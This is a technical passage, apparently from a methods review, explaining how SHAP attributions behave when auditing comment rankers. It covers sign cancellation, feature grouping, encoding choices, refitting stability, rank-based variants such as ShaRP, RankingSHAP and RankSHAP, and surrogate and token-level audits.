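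To check for this, Kim and colleagues select the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP, fit a linear regression to the model's own scores, and report how much of the variation the regression reproduces. For the invented ranker, the regression coefficient of politeness would be −0.05 (before any rescaling), and the regression would reproduce about 71% of the variation. The missing 29% shows that one slope per feature leaves something out, in this case the dependence on the forum.

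### Why mean signed SHAP can mislead

Mean signed SHAP averages a feature's SHAP values with their plus and minus signs kept. Over the background data, this average is zero for every feature, whatever the model, so it shows neither the size nor the direction of a feature's effect, although it seems to offer both.

Under conditional filling, the payoff of a coalition S for one comment is the mean score of all background comments that share its values for the features in S. Averaging these payoffs over the background weights each group's mean by the group's size, which always gives the overall mean score. Adding a feature to S therefore leaves the average payoff unchanged, so the feature's average SHAP value is zero. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) give this proof in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* and call averaging signed contributions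 "pointless".

Their proof covers conditional filling, but the result also extends to interventional filling. We derived this extension and the forum averages below from the definitions and the invented ranker, not from the literature. Take two comments, x and b, and explain x with b as the only background comment. Starting from b, we switch the features one at a time to their values in x and record how much the score changes when politeness switches. Then we explain b with x as the background, switching the features back in reverse order. This follows the same path backwards, so switching politeness changes the score by the same amount with the opposite sign.

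The SHAP values of politeness average to zero over the whole background. Every joining order has a reverse, and SHAP weights all orders equally, so the value for comment b against comment x is minus the value for x against b. The average includes each pair of comments in both directions, so these values cancel. This holds even when features are correlated or interact. The only exception is the original version of TreeSHAP, which can give a non-zero average over its training data when features are correlated, because it only approximates conditional filling.

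Apart from sampling noise and that approximation, only a difference between the audited comments and the background can make a feature's mean signed value non-zero. By the efficiency property, the mean signed values of all the features add up to the mean score of the audited comments minus the mean score of the background, so each feature's mean is its share of that gap. In a linear ranker with interventional filling, this share is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's average values in the two sets. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues similarly that, for a single item, a feature exactly at its mean contributes nothing to the score's deviation from the mean.

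Suppose an auditor explains only comments from debate forums, and one in five of them is polite. The mean signed SHAP of "polite" is

0.2 × (−0.0875) + 0.8 × 0.0875 = +0.0525

Politeness lowers the score of any of these debate-forum comments by 0.3, but its mean attribution is positive, so the auditor might conclude that the ranker rewards it. The mean is positive because most of the comments are impolite and so receive positive attributions. If four in five were polite, the mean would be −0.0525 with the same ranker.

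In an advice forum where one comment in five is polite, the mean is 0.2 × 0.0375 − 0.8 × 0.0375 = −0.0225. Anyone comparing the two forums would think the ranker rewards politeness in debate and penalises it in advice, which is backwards.

The +0.0525 is arithmetically correct. If half of the debate comments cite evidence, their mean score is 0.29, which is 0.035 below the background mean. "Polite" contributes +0.0525 to this gap, "debate" contributes −0.0875 and "evidence" contributes nothing. The auditor correctly explained why the debate comments score lower on average, but then used the result to answer a different question.

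The positive mean SHAP value that *VASTU* reports for prosocial language in advice communities is therefore not enough to conclude that those communities' models reward it. An auditor also needs the feature's distribution in both the audited and the background comments, a dependence plot, or a test that changes a comment's politeness and records the new score.

The sign of a mean SHAP value close to zero may also depend on whether the values are computed for log-odds or probabilities. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds such disagreements in sign near a feature's average value.

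Signed averages carry information about a whole model if the payoff is something other than the score. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), the payoff can be the probability that a classifier gives to an item's true class. If half of the comments are "high" and the classifier gives the correct class an average probability of 0.7, the features' averages add up to 0.2, the improvement over an even guess. Kelen and colleagues use squared error as the payoff, so the averages add up to the reduction in error. Both versions measure how much a feature helps to predict votes. A feature that always lowers the score can have a high average, so these averages don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score either.

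### Groups and shared credit

Text audits often have too many features to report one by one. In *VASTU*, Goyal and colleagues sort more than 80 features into 11 groups. One group is prosociality, and another, the cognitive group, combines LIWC's categories for cognitive processes, insight, causation, certainty and tentativeness. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021), which applies SHAP to hospital data, recommends starting with a summary plot, then making dependence plots for the interesting features, and only then grouping features that have similar meanings or whose SHAP values vary together.

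Summing SHAP values within a group is natural because the group totals still add up to the score minus the background mean. For some features it is almost unavoidable. A model may take smoking status as two columns, "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no", and SHAP can then credit a non-smoker twice for the same fact. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) adds up the columns in such cases.

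However, a sum can hide opposite effects. If politeness contributes −0.10 and support contributes +0.10 to each comment's score, the prosociality total is zero, and the group looks irrelevant although the ranker responds strongly to both. Averaging the absolute values of the totals doesn't help, because the cancellation has already happened within each comment. Averaging each feature's absolute values before summing would give 0.20, but wouldn't show whether the features raise or lower the score.

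A group's total also generally differs from the value the group would get as a single player. Suppose a ranker subtracts 0.3 only if a comment is polite, supportive and in a debate forum, and the background comment has none of these traits. Each of the three features gets −0.1, so the two prosocial features total −0.2. If those two are treated as one player, they split the penalty equally with the forum feature and get −0.15. Neither figure is wrong, but the total depends on how finely the auditor divided prosociality into features.

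*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) sums SHAP values over blocks of features, such as those for a response's complexity or emotion, and plots each block's total against the difference between two responses. Trend lines then show whether the effect grows steadily or bends, which a single average per block would hide. The line is straight for complexity and curved for emotion.

The main argument for grouping is that SHAP can divide the credit among correlated features almost arbitrarily. Imagine that in some dataset every polite comment is supportive and every supportive comment is polite. Three rankers add 0.2 for politeness, 0.2 for support, or 0.1 for each. All three give every comment the same score, so no test of accuracy can separate them. With half of the comments polite, interventional SHAP values for politeness and support in a polite comment are

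- +0.10 and 0 for the ranker that uses politeness,
- 0 and +0.10 for the ranker that uses support,
- +0.05 each for the ranker that uses both.

The group total is +0.10 in all three rankers. Conditional filling would give each feature +0.05 in all three, which hides the difference between their rules. Real scores for these traits overlap much less, but the correlations in Wang and Jurgens's ratings are high enough for a boosted model to use one feature partly in place of another. An auditor can therefore say more about prosocial tone as a whole than about politeness in particular, provided that the features in the group don't have opposing effects on the score.

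SHAP can also assign the credit for tone to features outside the group. Some combinations of the numbers in a sentence embedding probably reflect how friendly the text sounds, so a ranker that uses both embeddings and a politeness score may respond to tone mostly through the embeddings. The politeness score would then get a small SHAP value even if tone strongly affects the ranking.

The sign can change as well. Suppose a ranker uses the rule score = 0.4 + 0.3·warm − 0.1·polite, where "warm" is the value along a direction in the embeddings and rises by 1 whenever a writer makes a comment polite. With "warm" held fixed, the ranker penalises politeness by 0.1, but no writer can change the politeness feature alone. A polite rewrite raises both inputs and adds 0.2 to the score, so it would be false to conclude from the penalty on the politeness input that the ranker penalises polite comments.

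Goyal and colleagues limit *VASTU*'s SHAP analysis to models whose features have readable meanings, because the internal representations of a transformer (a type of neural network) are harder to interpret. This should reduce the problem but not remove it, because SHAP can attribute the effect of tone to a dictionary count of positive-emotion words, much as it can to an embedding.

### How the encoding of a feature changes its rank

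Before an auditor runs SHAP, someone has decided how to store each feature. Politeness might be a score from 0 to 1, a label of "polite" or "impolite", or one of five levels. Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of such choices on survey data about 46,144 people in Virginia, using XGBoost models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They replaced exact age with age ranges, retrained the model, and compared where age ranked among the features for each person before and after the change.

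Age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. That is a smaller change than it sounds, because the researchers split each categorical feature into several columns, so the ranking had more than the original eight features. For people whose most important feature had been age, it often dropped three to five places. Age became more important again as the number of buckets grew. Merging racial categories reduced the importance of race almost to nothing in some cases.

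These results don't quite show that SHAP was wrong, because a model trained on wide age ranges has less information about age and may rely on it less. The lower rank could accurately describe the new model, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the old one.

Another of the team's experiments is harder to excuse, because the model stayed the same and only the inputs to the explanation changed. The researchers sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. For one person, this moved age from first to fifth in the ranking of features, and the size of its SHAP value fell from 0.99 to 0.37. They then used an optimiser to choose range boundaries that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. On the income data, at least 88% of the resulting explanations still implied the model's original prediction for the person. A lender could use this method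 to hide its reliance on age from an auditor who receives only processed data.

For a comment ranker, the danger is more likely to be accidental. Suppose the model lowers the score of only extremely polite comments. An auditor who labels every comment with a politeness score above 0.5 as "polite" mixes these with a larger number of mildly polite ones, so the penalty looks smaller than it is. Any finding about politeness therefore applies only to the way the auditor recorded it.

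### Refitting the model

Training boosted trees often involves randomness, such as in which rows or features each tree may use. One way to test a ranking of features is to refit the model with different random seeds and see whether the ranking changes. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) used data on 30,000 credit card accounts from Taiwan to train 100 XGBoost models, with the same settings but different seeds, to predict which customers would default the following month. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

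Lin and Wang ranked 79 features in each of 100 models by the sum of their absolute SHAP values. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. A marker for payments eight months late in April 2005 came last in all 100. Ranks in the middle varied much more. A marker for customers who were using revolving credit in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

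Features in the middle tend to have similar totals, so a small change in one can move it past many others. Overlap between features may also shift their ranks. Other columns record the use of revolving credit in neighbouring months, and a slightly different set of trees could plausibly split on a different month. The stability at the bottom is less impressive because only two of the 30,000 accounts had the marker that always came last. A feature this rare has a tiny total in any model, even if it matters a lot for those two customers.

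The overall agreement between the rankings was 0.9775 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure, Kendall's W, is high because the features at the top and bottom of the rankings hardly move, even though a feature can fall 46 places. Lin and Wang also report that the agreement was far better than chance, but random orderings are a very low standard for models trained on the same task. They note that they studied only one dataset and one type of model. They also ranked features by the size of their attributions, so the rankings from the 100 models can't show how often a mid-ranked feature's effect would change direction, which is what someone auditing politeness would most need to know.

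Even perfect agreement wouldn't make a summary correct. If the auditor in the debate forum example explains 10,000 comments, the standard error of the mean is 0.0007, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean signed SHAP of "polite" runs from about 0.051 to 0.054. Repeating the audit on a new sample would almost certainly give another small positive number, even though politeness lowers the score by 0.3. Kim and colleagues therefore report stability under resampling separately from the accuracy of their regression, and cite work showing that explanations can become more stable without becoming more faithful to the model.

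Mean absolute SHAP can be just as consistently wrong. *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns against calling a feature irrelevant because its SHAP value is zero for one item, and suggests checking whether its values vary across all items. But *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a model for which this check fails. The data points lie on a ring, and one feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point, although the model's output depends on it.

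The example works because interventional filling combines values from different items and so runs the model on points off the ring, which never occur in the data. The researchers used an optimisation program to find a function whose outputs at those points made the contributions cancel. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a function, but interventional filling also runs text rankers on impossible inputs.

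Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that the auditor shuffle each column of the data separately, compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, and average the absolute values. They prove that if this average is small, removing the feature has little effect on the model's output. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, even when its estimates of the true SHAP values are poor. An auditor can therefore use this method to show that politeness has little effect on the score, but not to determine whether the model rewards or penalises it.

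Refitting the ranker also cannot correct the labels. A hundred text-only rankers trained on votes that partly reflect timing may all learn the same distortion. Their agreement would be good evidence only about what such rankers learn from this data.

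## What changes when the output is an order rather than a score?

Forum readers see the order of comments but usually don't see the ranker's scores. They might ask an auditor why a particular supportive comment ranks below a particular combative one. SHAP values for the supportive comment explain why its score differs from the mean score of the background data, not why it ranks below the combative comment.

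The feature that contributes most to a comment's score may not explain its rank, as the invented ranker from the debate forum example shows. Suppose two comments in that forum both cite evidence, but one is polite and supportive and scores 0.2, while the other is combative and scores 0.5. For the supportive comment, "debate" has the largest SHAP value, so an auditor looking for the main reason for its score would name the forum. But both comments are in that forum and they differ only in politeness, so politeness explains their order.

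Subtracting the combative comment's SHAP values from the supportive one's helps only partly. Both comments share the "debate" feature, yet it still gets −0.125 of the −0.3 difference because half of the background data comes from advice forums. With a background of only debate comments, half of them polite, "debate" gets zero. "Polite" then gets −0.15 in the supportive comment and +0.15 in the combative one, which accounts for the whole −0.3 difference.

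### How the smallest weight can decide the top places

A feature's weight in a score may not show how much it affects the ranking, even when the formula is simple and everyone can read it. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with eight college applicants. The formula weights grades and test scores at 0.4 each and essays at 0.2, and the college interviews the top four. Ranking the applicants by essay alone gives the same top four in the same order, although the essay has the lowest weight.

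This happens because grades and test score add up to 9 for each of the six best applicants. Together they contribute 3.6 points to each total, so only the essay separates these applicants. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values for the scores would still put the essay last. With the eight applicants as background data, the essay's value is 0.175, while grades and test score have 0.225 each.

The example is better evidence about the order at the top than about who gets an interview. Under both rules, applicants tie for fourth place, and alphabetical order seems to break the tie. With the same tie-break, ranking by test score alone would select the same four applicants in a slightly different order.

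The score can also change without changing the rank. The applicant in third place has a total of 4.4. One more point for her essay would raise it to 4.6, tying her with the two applicants above her, but she would still be third.

### Explaining one item's place

ShaRP replaces the score in Shapley's formula with the item's rank, or with 1 if the item is in the top k and 0 if it isn't. For each coalition, the program keeps the item's own values for the features in the coalition and copies the rest from another item in the data. It puts this hybrid into the list in place of the original, leaves the other items unchanged, and records the hybrid's rank. The coalition's payoff is the average result over many hybrids, which in the top-k version is the share that reach the top k.

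Because the copied values come from the ranked items themselves, a feature with the same value in every item never changes and gets an attribution of exactly zero. If every comment in a list from one debate forum contained the word "debate", the explanation would attribute none of the order to that word.

The four Shapley axioms still hold for ranks, but additivity loses its main practical use because a comment's rank is not the sum of the ranks that a boosted ranker's separate trees would give it. A program therefore can't explain each tree separately and add up the results. Pliatsika and colleagues report that computing exact rank values took 0.02 seconds per item for 189 items with five features, but about 33 minutes per item for 3,546 items with ten features. Sampling only 20 comparison items and reusing stored model outputs cut the longer time to about nine seconds, with little loss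 of accuracy.

The main example is CS Rankings, which orders 189 American computer science departments by their publications in four areas. Texas A&M University is 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributes most to its score, followed by AI and systems, while theory lowers the score. For its rank, systems contributes most, raising the department about 21 places, followed by AI with 20, interdisciplinary research with 19 and theory with 2. Theory can lower the score but improve the rank because a few very productive departments pull up the mean score. More than 70% of departments are below that mean, so a department can be below it and still rank above most others.

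Pliatsika and colleagues conclude that Texas A&M should concentrate on systems research to improve its rank. This doesn't follow, because Shapley values don't measure the effect of changing a feature. Publishing more in another area might raise the department's rank further.

They also audited two learned rankers on a dataset of applicants to a moving company, with sex, race and weight-lifting ability as features. One ranker relied on race but hardly on sex, and race raised some applicants by roughly 400 places in a list of 2,000. The other ranker relied on all three features. The effects also varied with position in the list, so an average over all applicants would have hidden some of them.

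### Explaining a whole list

Two other methods explain the order of all the items at once. To use Shapley's formula, they first have to reduce that order to a single number.

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) uses Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are. Tau is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. If two neighbours in a list of four swap places, five of the six pairs still match, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

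For each coalition, RankingSHAP takes the absent features' values from one background item and gives them to every item in the list. It then ranks the altered items and computes tau between the new order and the original. A feature gets a high value if the ranker can't reproduce its original order without it. The payoff can also be computed for only the top k items, or measure how far a single item moves.

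Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on an artificial hiring model whose rule they wrote. The model adds up a candidate's skills, experience and grades. It multiplies the total by 0.7 for graduates of one disfavoured university, and by 0.1 for candidates who neither meet the job requirements nor attended a favoured university. In one list, every candidate met the requirements. Ordinary SHAP still rated that feature highly, because meeting the requirements greatly raises each candidate's score. RankingSHAP gave it a value of about zero, because it didn't help to order these candidates.

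Explaining a ranking takes more computation than explaining one item's score because the ranker must score the whole list again for every sample. For a search dataset with 136 features, Heuss and colleagues reduced the background from 100 items to 20 to save time.

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2025) uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure of ranking quality, as the payoff. NDCG divides each document's relevance score by log₂(position + 1), so relevant documents count for more near the top. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the largest sum that any order of the same documents could reach. The relevance scores can come from human judges or from the ranker's own scores. If they come from the ranker, the original order has an NDCG of exactly 1.

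In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, the features are words. When a word is absent from a coalition, the program deletes it from the query and from every document, although their general definition replaces an absent feature with its mean. There are too many words to compute exact Shapley values, so the team estimates them with KernelSHAP, using up to 5,000 samples per list. The program has to sort the documents again for each sample.

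Neither tau nor NDCG records the direction of a feature's effect. Politeness gets a positive value whether a ranker consistently places polite comments higher or lower, because the feature is needed to reproduce the ranker's order in both cases. In the hiring experiment, the university feature got a high value both when the model favoured one candidate's university and when it disfavoured another's. Heuss and colleagues could tell the two cases apart because they knew the candidates and the rule.

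### Explaining a pair

ShaRP has a separate method for comparing two items, which explains one using the other as the only background item. Every hybrid then combines features of just those two items, and a feature with the same value in both gets a contribution of zero. For example, Georgia Tech is fifth in CS Rankings and Stanford is sixth, although Stanford has higher figures in AI, theory and interdisciplinary research. In the pairwise values, Georgia Tech's lead comes from systems, which improves its rank by about five places relative to Stanford and outweighs the other three areas.

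Pliatsika and colleagues state that the pairwise values add up to half the difference between the two items' outcomes. This doesn't seem to match their definition. When the payoff is the score and the other item is the only one in the background, the efficiency property makes the values add up to the whole difference. They would add up to half if the background contained both items.

An auditor can do the score version of this calculation with ordinary software, because the interventional version of TreeSHAP accepts a single comment as the background. An audit of a classifier that labels comments one at a time, such as *VASTU*'s, could therefore explain why one comment scored lower than another just by replacing the general background with the other comment, without retraining anything.

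*Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) deals with a different kind of model, which takes two items together and predicts which one wins. The payoff in its method, Pref-SHAP, is the strength of the model's preference for the first item over the second, and swapping the items reverses its sign. Pref-SHAP removes a feature from both items together and fills it in conditionally, using each item's known features. As with the unused "thanks" feature earlier, conditional filling can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

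Joining the two items' features into one list and applying ordinary SHAP would be simpler, but Hu and colleagues object that this squares the number of coalitions. It can also give the same feature different values depending on which item comes first.

Pref-SHAP has a second calculation for context, meaning facts about the comparison itself, such as the court surface in a tennis match. This calculation holds both items fixed and treats only the context features as unknown. For two comments in the same thread, the forum is context.

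Hu and colleagues designed Pref-SHAP for preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They created 1,000 artificial items in three groups and simulated 40,000 contests. When the items came from different groups, the feature that decided the winner depended on which two groups met. Their pairwise model reached an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.71 for a model that gave each item one score. For contests between two of the groups, Pref-SHAP identified the deciding feature, while SHAP values for the single-score model did not. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because the single-score model had not learned the rule and even a perfect explanation of that model couldn't have revealed it.

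On 60,000 Pokémon battles, the pairwise model had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the single-score model. Pref-SHAP showed that speed mattered as well as type. On 95,359 professional tennis matches, the pairwise model's AUROC was only 0.58. Hu and colleagues still use that model to explain Novak Djokovic's defeats, which it links to clay courts, indoor play and shorter opponents. Because guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, these explanations are weak evidence about why players lose.

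The calculations also take a lot of computing time. The software is for kernel models, which predict the outcome of a comparison from its similarity to past comparisons. Fitting such a model exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the amount of data, so the software uses an approximation. The conditional averages require further fits for every coalition.

### Why is the supportive comment below the combative one?

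The table applies each definition to the two comments from the debate forum to show how much the answers differ. The background is again half debate and half advice, and half of it is polite. RankSHAP uses the ranker's scores as relevance and replaces absent features with their means. If the comments tie, tau is set to zero and NDCG to its average over the two possible orders.

| Calculation | "polite" | "debate" | "evidence" | What the values divide up |
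|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP, supportive comment | −0.0875 | −0.1875 | +0.15 | its score minus the mean |
| ShaRP, pairwise, score as payoff | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | the gap between the two scores |
| Pref-SHAP, features of the comments | −0.3 | – | 0 | the preference in this forum |
| Pref-SHAP, context | – | −0.25 | – | the change in preference once the forum is known |
| RankingSHAP | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | the rise in tau from 0 to 1 |
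| RankSHAP | +0.09 | 0 | 0 | the rise in NDCG from 0.91 to 1 |

ShaRP's pairwise method shows most directly that the supportive comment ranks lower because it is polite. Pref-SHAP gives the same explanation and also measures the effect of the forum. The ranker prefers the combative comment by 0.05 on average when the forum is unknown, and by 0.3 in a debate forum, so the forum contributes −0.25 to the preference for the supportive comment.

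If Pref-SHAP treated the forum as an ordinary feature of each comment rather than as separate context, its values for this ranker would be the same as those from subtracting one comment's SHAP values from the other's, with −0.125 for "debate". The method's main advantage is that it can handle cycles of preference, but that doesn't help here because a ranker that sorts comments by one score can't produce them.

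RankingSHAP gives half the credit to the forum, although both comments share it. Comments in the same forum have the same value of "debate", so that feature alone can't move one above another. But the order of the two comments would reverse if both were in an advice forum, so the order depends on the forum as well as on politeness. In the hiring example, by contrast, failing the job requirements would have reduced nearly every candidate's score in the same proportion, leaving the order almost unchanged. A shared feature is therefore irrelevant to the order only if it doesn't change how the other features count.

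RankSHAP gives the forum no credit because it sets an unknown forum to 0.5, halfway between advice and debate. At that value, this ranker still scores the combative comment slightly higher, so politeness alone reproduces the order. RankingSHAP would also give politeness all the credit if it replaced absent features with their means, so the two methods disagree about this pair only because they treat absent features differently.

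The positive signs are the bigger problem for an audit of prosocial language. In the advice forum, where the supportive comment ranks above the combative one, RankingSHAP gives the same three numbers as in the debate forum. To learn whether politeness raises or lowers a comment's rank, an auditor needs to use one of the pairwise methods, or change the comment's politeness and rank it again.

### Where the methods' authors disagree

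Chowdhury and colleagues propose four axioms for explaining rankings: versions of efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, plus monotonicity, which is close to SHAP's consistency property. They report that RankSHAP satisfies all four and RankingSHAP none. Heuss and colleagues, however, state that RankingSHAP inherits SHAP's axioms.

Heuss and colleagues appear to be right that RankingSHAP satisfies these axioms, because Shapley's formula satisfies them for any payoff and RankingSHAP passes tau to an ordinary SHAP program. Apart from sampling error, its values add up to 1 minus the average tau when every feature is absent, where 1 is the tau of the original order with itself. Tau compares pairs of documents, and a feature that changes no document's score leaves every pair as it was. This answers Chowdhury and colleagues' objection that even an irrelevant feature could change the number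 of pairs that tau compares.

They also argue that RankSHAP satisfies the axioms because NDCG is a sum over documents. But the axioms concern how the payoff depends on features, so the payoff doesn't have to be a sum over documents. Their conditions for a good measure of ranking quality don't single out NDCG either. One condition is that the measure should never fall when a document becomes more relevant, but NDCG can fall when a badly placed document becomes more relevant. This isn't a problem within a single explanation, where relevance stays fixed. The axioms allow both tau and NDCG, so the choice between them has to depend on what the auditor wants to know.

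Another dispute is about scope. Pliatsika and colleagues object that RankSHAP and RankingSHAP alter all the items at once, so they can't explain one applicant's result in lending or hiring. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that ShaRP doesn't explain whole lists. Both descriptions are mostly fair, although RankingSHAP can use a single item's position as its payoff.

The experiments don't settle which method is best, because each team's test favours its own definition of importance. Chowdhury and colleagues tried to rebuild each ranking from its explanation. They kept the seven most important words, added up the values of those that each document contained, sorted the documents by total, and computed tau against the original order. They used 250 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches. With a BERT ranker and ten documents per query, RankSHAP scored 0.59 and RankingSHAP 0.45.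 With 100 documents, the scores fell to 0.39 and 0.28.

RankSHAP scored higher than its rivals with every ranker and list length that Chowdhury and colleagues tried, but the size of its lead is unclear. They report a lead of 25.78% over the best rival in the main text and 16.7% over RankingSHAP in an appendix, while their results table implies an average of about 30% over RankingSHAP, the best rival throughout. The test also assumes that a word with a positive value should move a document up, which is reasonable in search, where matching words usually raise a document's score. In a forum where politeness lowers the score, the test would move polite comments in the wrong direction.

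Heuss and colleagues compare explanations on two search datasets with reference values estimated from 65,536 samples. Those values use the same formula and payoff as RankingSHAP, so the comparison can show how closely a method approximates that definition, but not whether tau is a better payoff than NDCG. Pliatsika and colleagues check whether an item's values add up to its rank. The sums match almost perfectly, as the efficiency property guarantees.

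Two of the teams also tested whether the explanations help people. Chowdhury and colleagues asked 30 participants to put five passages in order using a bar chart of important words. The participants' orders had an average tau of 0.56 with RankSHAP's charts, 0.52 with RankingSHAP's and 0.23 with random ones. Chowdhury and colleagues report RankSHAP's lead as 19.1%, but it is about 8% by these figures. In the study by Pliatsika and colleagues, seven people saw explanations of ranks and six saw explanations of scores. Those with rank explanations answered 73% of the questions about CS Rankings correctly, against 67% for the others. Pliatsika and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, which is fair given a six-point difference among 13 people.

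## What have audits of text and metadata features found?

An auditor using SHAP has to decide whether the players are the model's own inputs, the words of the text, or separately measured traits. Each choice leads to a different kind of audit.

- A direct audit explains a model whose inputs already have readable meanings, as in *VASTU*. It can show how the score depends on those inputs, but it only works for models of this kind.
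- Word-level attribution hides some of the words in a text and records how an opaque model's score changes. Because it runs the ranker itself, it can show which words matter to the score of a particular text. But it gives a value for "thanks" in one comment, not for politeness in general.
- A surrogate audit measures traits of many texts, fits a second model that predicts the opaque model's output from those traits, and applies SHAP to the second model. It can cover any trait, including who wrote the text. But it shows only which traits go together with the opaque model's output, because that model may not use any of them.

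### Which comments get a reply in Alzheimer's forums

An audit can explain forms of approval other than votes. In *Catalysts of Conversation*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied TalkingPoint and ALZConnected, two large forums for people caring for relatives with dementia. They trained boosted trees to predict which comment in a thread would get a reply from the person who started the thread. This was a direct audit because the model's inputs were readable. These included the emotions expressed in a comment's words, its overall sentiment, two readability scores, its shares of nouns and verbs, and its similarity to the opening post, based on shared words.

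The model reached an AUROC of 0.85 on TalkingPoint and 0.87 on ALZConnected, and the SHAP plots were similar for both forums. Comments with few words expressing surprise, disgust or joy were less likely to get a reply, while those with a more positive overall sentiment were more likely to get one. The shares of nouns and verbs hardly mattered. Comments that resembled the opening post were also less likely to get a reply. Ni and colleagues suggest that carers respond to comments that offer new information or emotional support, which tend not to repeat the original post.

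Readability had the most influence, but the direction of its effect is unclear. Higher scores on both the Flesch reading-ease index and the Gunning Fog index went with more replies. Ni and colleagues conclude that complex comments attract replies, but only the Gunning Fog result supports this, because a high Gunning Fog score means that a text is hard to read and a high Flesch score means that it is easy.

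A bigger problem is that, in building the dataset, the researchers compared the first comment in each thread that got a reply with the average of the comments that didn't. Averages are less extreme than single comments. If three unanswered comments have 0%, 0% and 6% emotional words, their average is 2%, a value that none of them has. A tree model could therefore learn to identify unanswered groups by their in-between values, without learning anything about what carers respond to.

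This might explain why logistic regression, which can't easily pick out a middle range, had an AUROC of only about 0.60 on the same data. It could also make low emotion look like a reason for being ignored. Threads with only one unanswered comment wouldn't have this problem. Ni and colleagues don't test for it, but comparing single comments with single comments would show whether it affects the results.

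The model also had no features for who wrote a comment or when. Like other text-only models, it may therefore attribute effects to wording when they have other causes, such as thread starters answering people they already know.

### Dividing a reward among words

Many rankers and reward models take in raw text instead of readable features, but an auditor can still use SHAP by treating each word as a feature. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this to help train chatbots. A reward model usually gives a whole response one score, which doesn't show how much each word contributed. The paper uses SHAP to divide that score among the response's tokens (words or parts of words).

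To find a token's contribution, a program replaces some tokens with a blank and runs the reward model on what remains. Koo and colleagues illustrate this with made-up rewards for the sentence "I like apples".

| Words left in the text | Reward |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

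Adding "I" raises the reward by 0.3 when no other word is present, by 0.4 when only "like" is present, by 0.1 when only "apples" is present, and by 0.4 when both are. Shapley's formula weights these changes by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives about 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples", and the unrounded values add up to 2.1. (Some of the intermediate steps that Koo and colleagues print don't match their table, but their final values do.)

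Exact Shapley values are impractical for longer texts because each additional token doubles the number of combinations. Koo and colleagues therefore use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that puts tokens into groups and considers only the orders in which each group's tokens are added consecutively. This leaves far fewer combinations to check.

Splitting a text into halves, then quarters, and so on down to single tokens reduces the number of combinations a program must test. A text of 64 tokens takes six rounds of splitting. To measure one token's effect, the program varies only the six blocks split off along the way, each either entirely present or entirely blank. That makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations per token and roughly 64 × 64 = 4,096 in total. In general, the total grows with the square of the number of tokens.

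Owen values don't equal Shapley values in general, although Koo and colleagues state that they provably do. If "I" and "like" form a group in their example, the four changes for "I" each get a weight of 1/4, and the value of "I" is 0.30 instead of 0.32. "Like" gets 0.60 and "apples" gets 1.20. The differences are small here, but they depend on how the program groups the words.

Masking also produces texts that nobody would write. Blanking out "not" in "I do not agree" leaves "I do ____ agree", and the reward model may never have been trained on anything like it. The change in score combines the effect of the word's meaning with the model's response to a gap. Deleting the word avoids the gap but reverses the meaning of the sentence. In both cases, the value for "agree" is an average over versions with and without "not", so it mixes the effect of agreeing with that of disagreeing. An auditor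 therefore can't use it to determine whether the model penalises agreement.

Koo and colleagues test whether word-level rewards improve training, not whether the attributions are accurate. Their results for SHAP alone are mixed. On one dataset, a judge model rated the chatbot trained with SHAP-based rewards above the chatbot before this training in 54% of comparisons, against 49% for a chatbot trained the ordinary way, with one score per response. On another dataset, the figures were 54% for SHAP and 58% for ordinary training. Combining SHAP with LIME and tuning the weight of each did better than ordinary training on both datasets.

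In an example response that Koo and colleagues examined, almost all the methods still gave credit to the end-of-text marker. They suspect this is because the reward model learns to produce its score at that marker. A word-level attribution can therefore be large without corresponding to anything a reader would notice.

Their method also converts the SHAP values into positive shares that add up to 1 before using them as rewards. For "I like apples", the shares would be about 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50. A word that lowered the score would still get a small positive share, so only the original SHAP values can show which words a reward model penalises.

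### Why a surrogate's fit comes first

A surrogate audit can measure politeness across thousands of texts, which is hard to do with word-level attribution. But its SHAP values explain the surrogate's predictions, not the opaque model's scores. They satisfy the efficiency property even when the surrogate matches those scores poorly, so an auditor can't detect a bad fit from the SHAP values alone.

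An auditor should therefore first report how well the surrogate predicts the opaque model's output for texts that weren't used to fit it. The usual measure is R², the share of variation in the output that the surrogate reproduces. If R² is 0.1, the surrogate misses 90% of the variation, so a ranking of features by its SHAP values is weak evidence of how the opaque model uses them.

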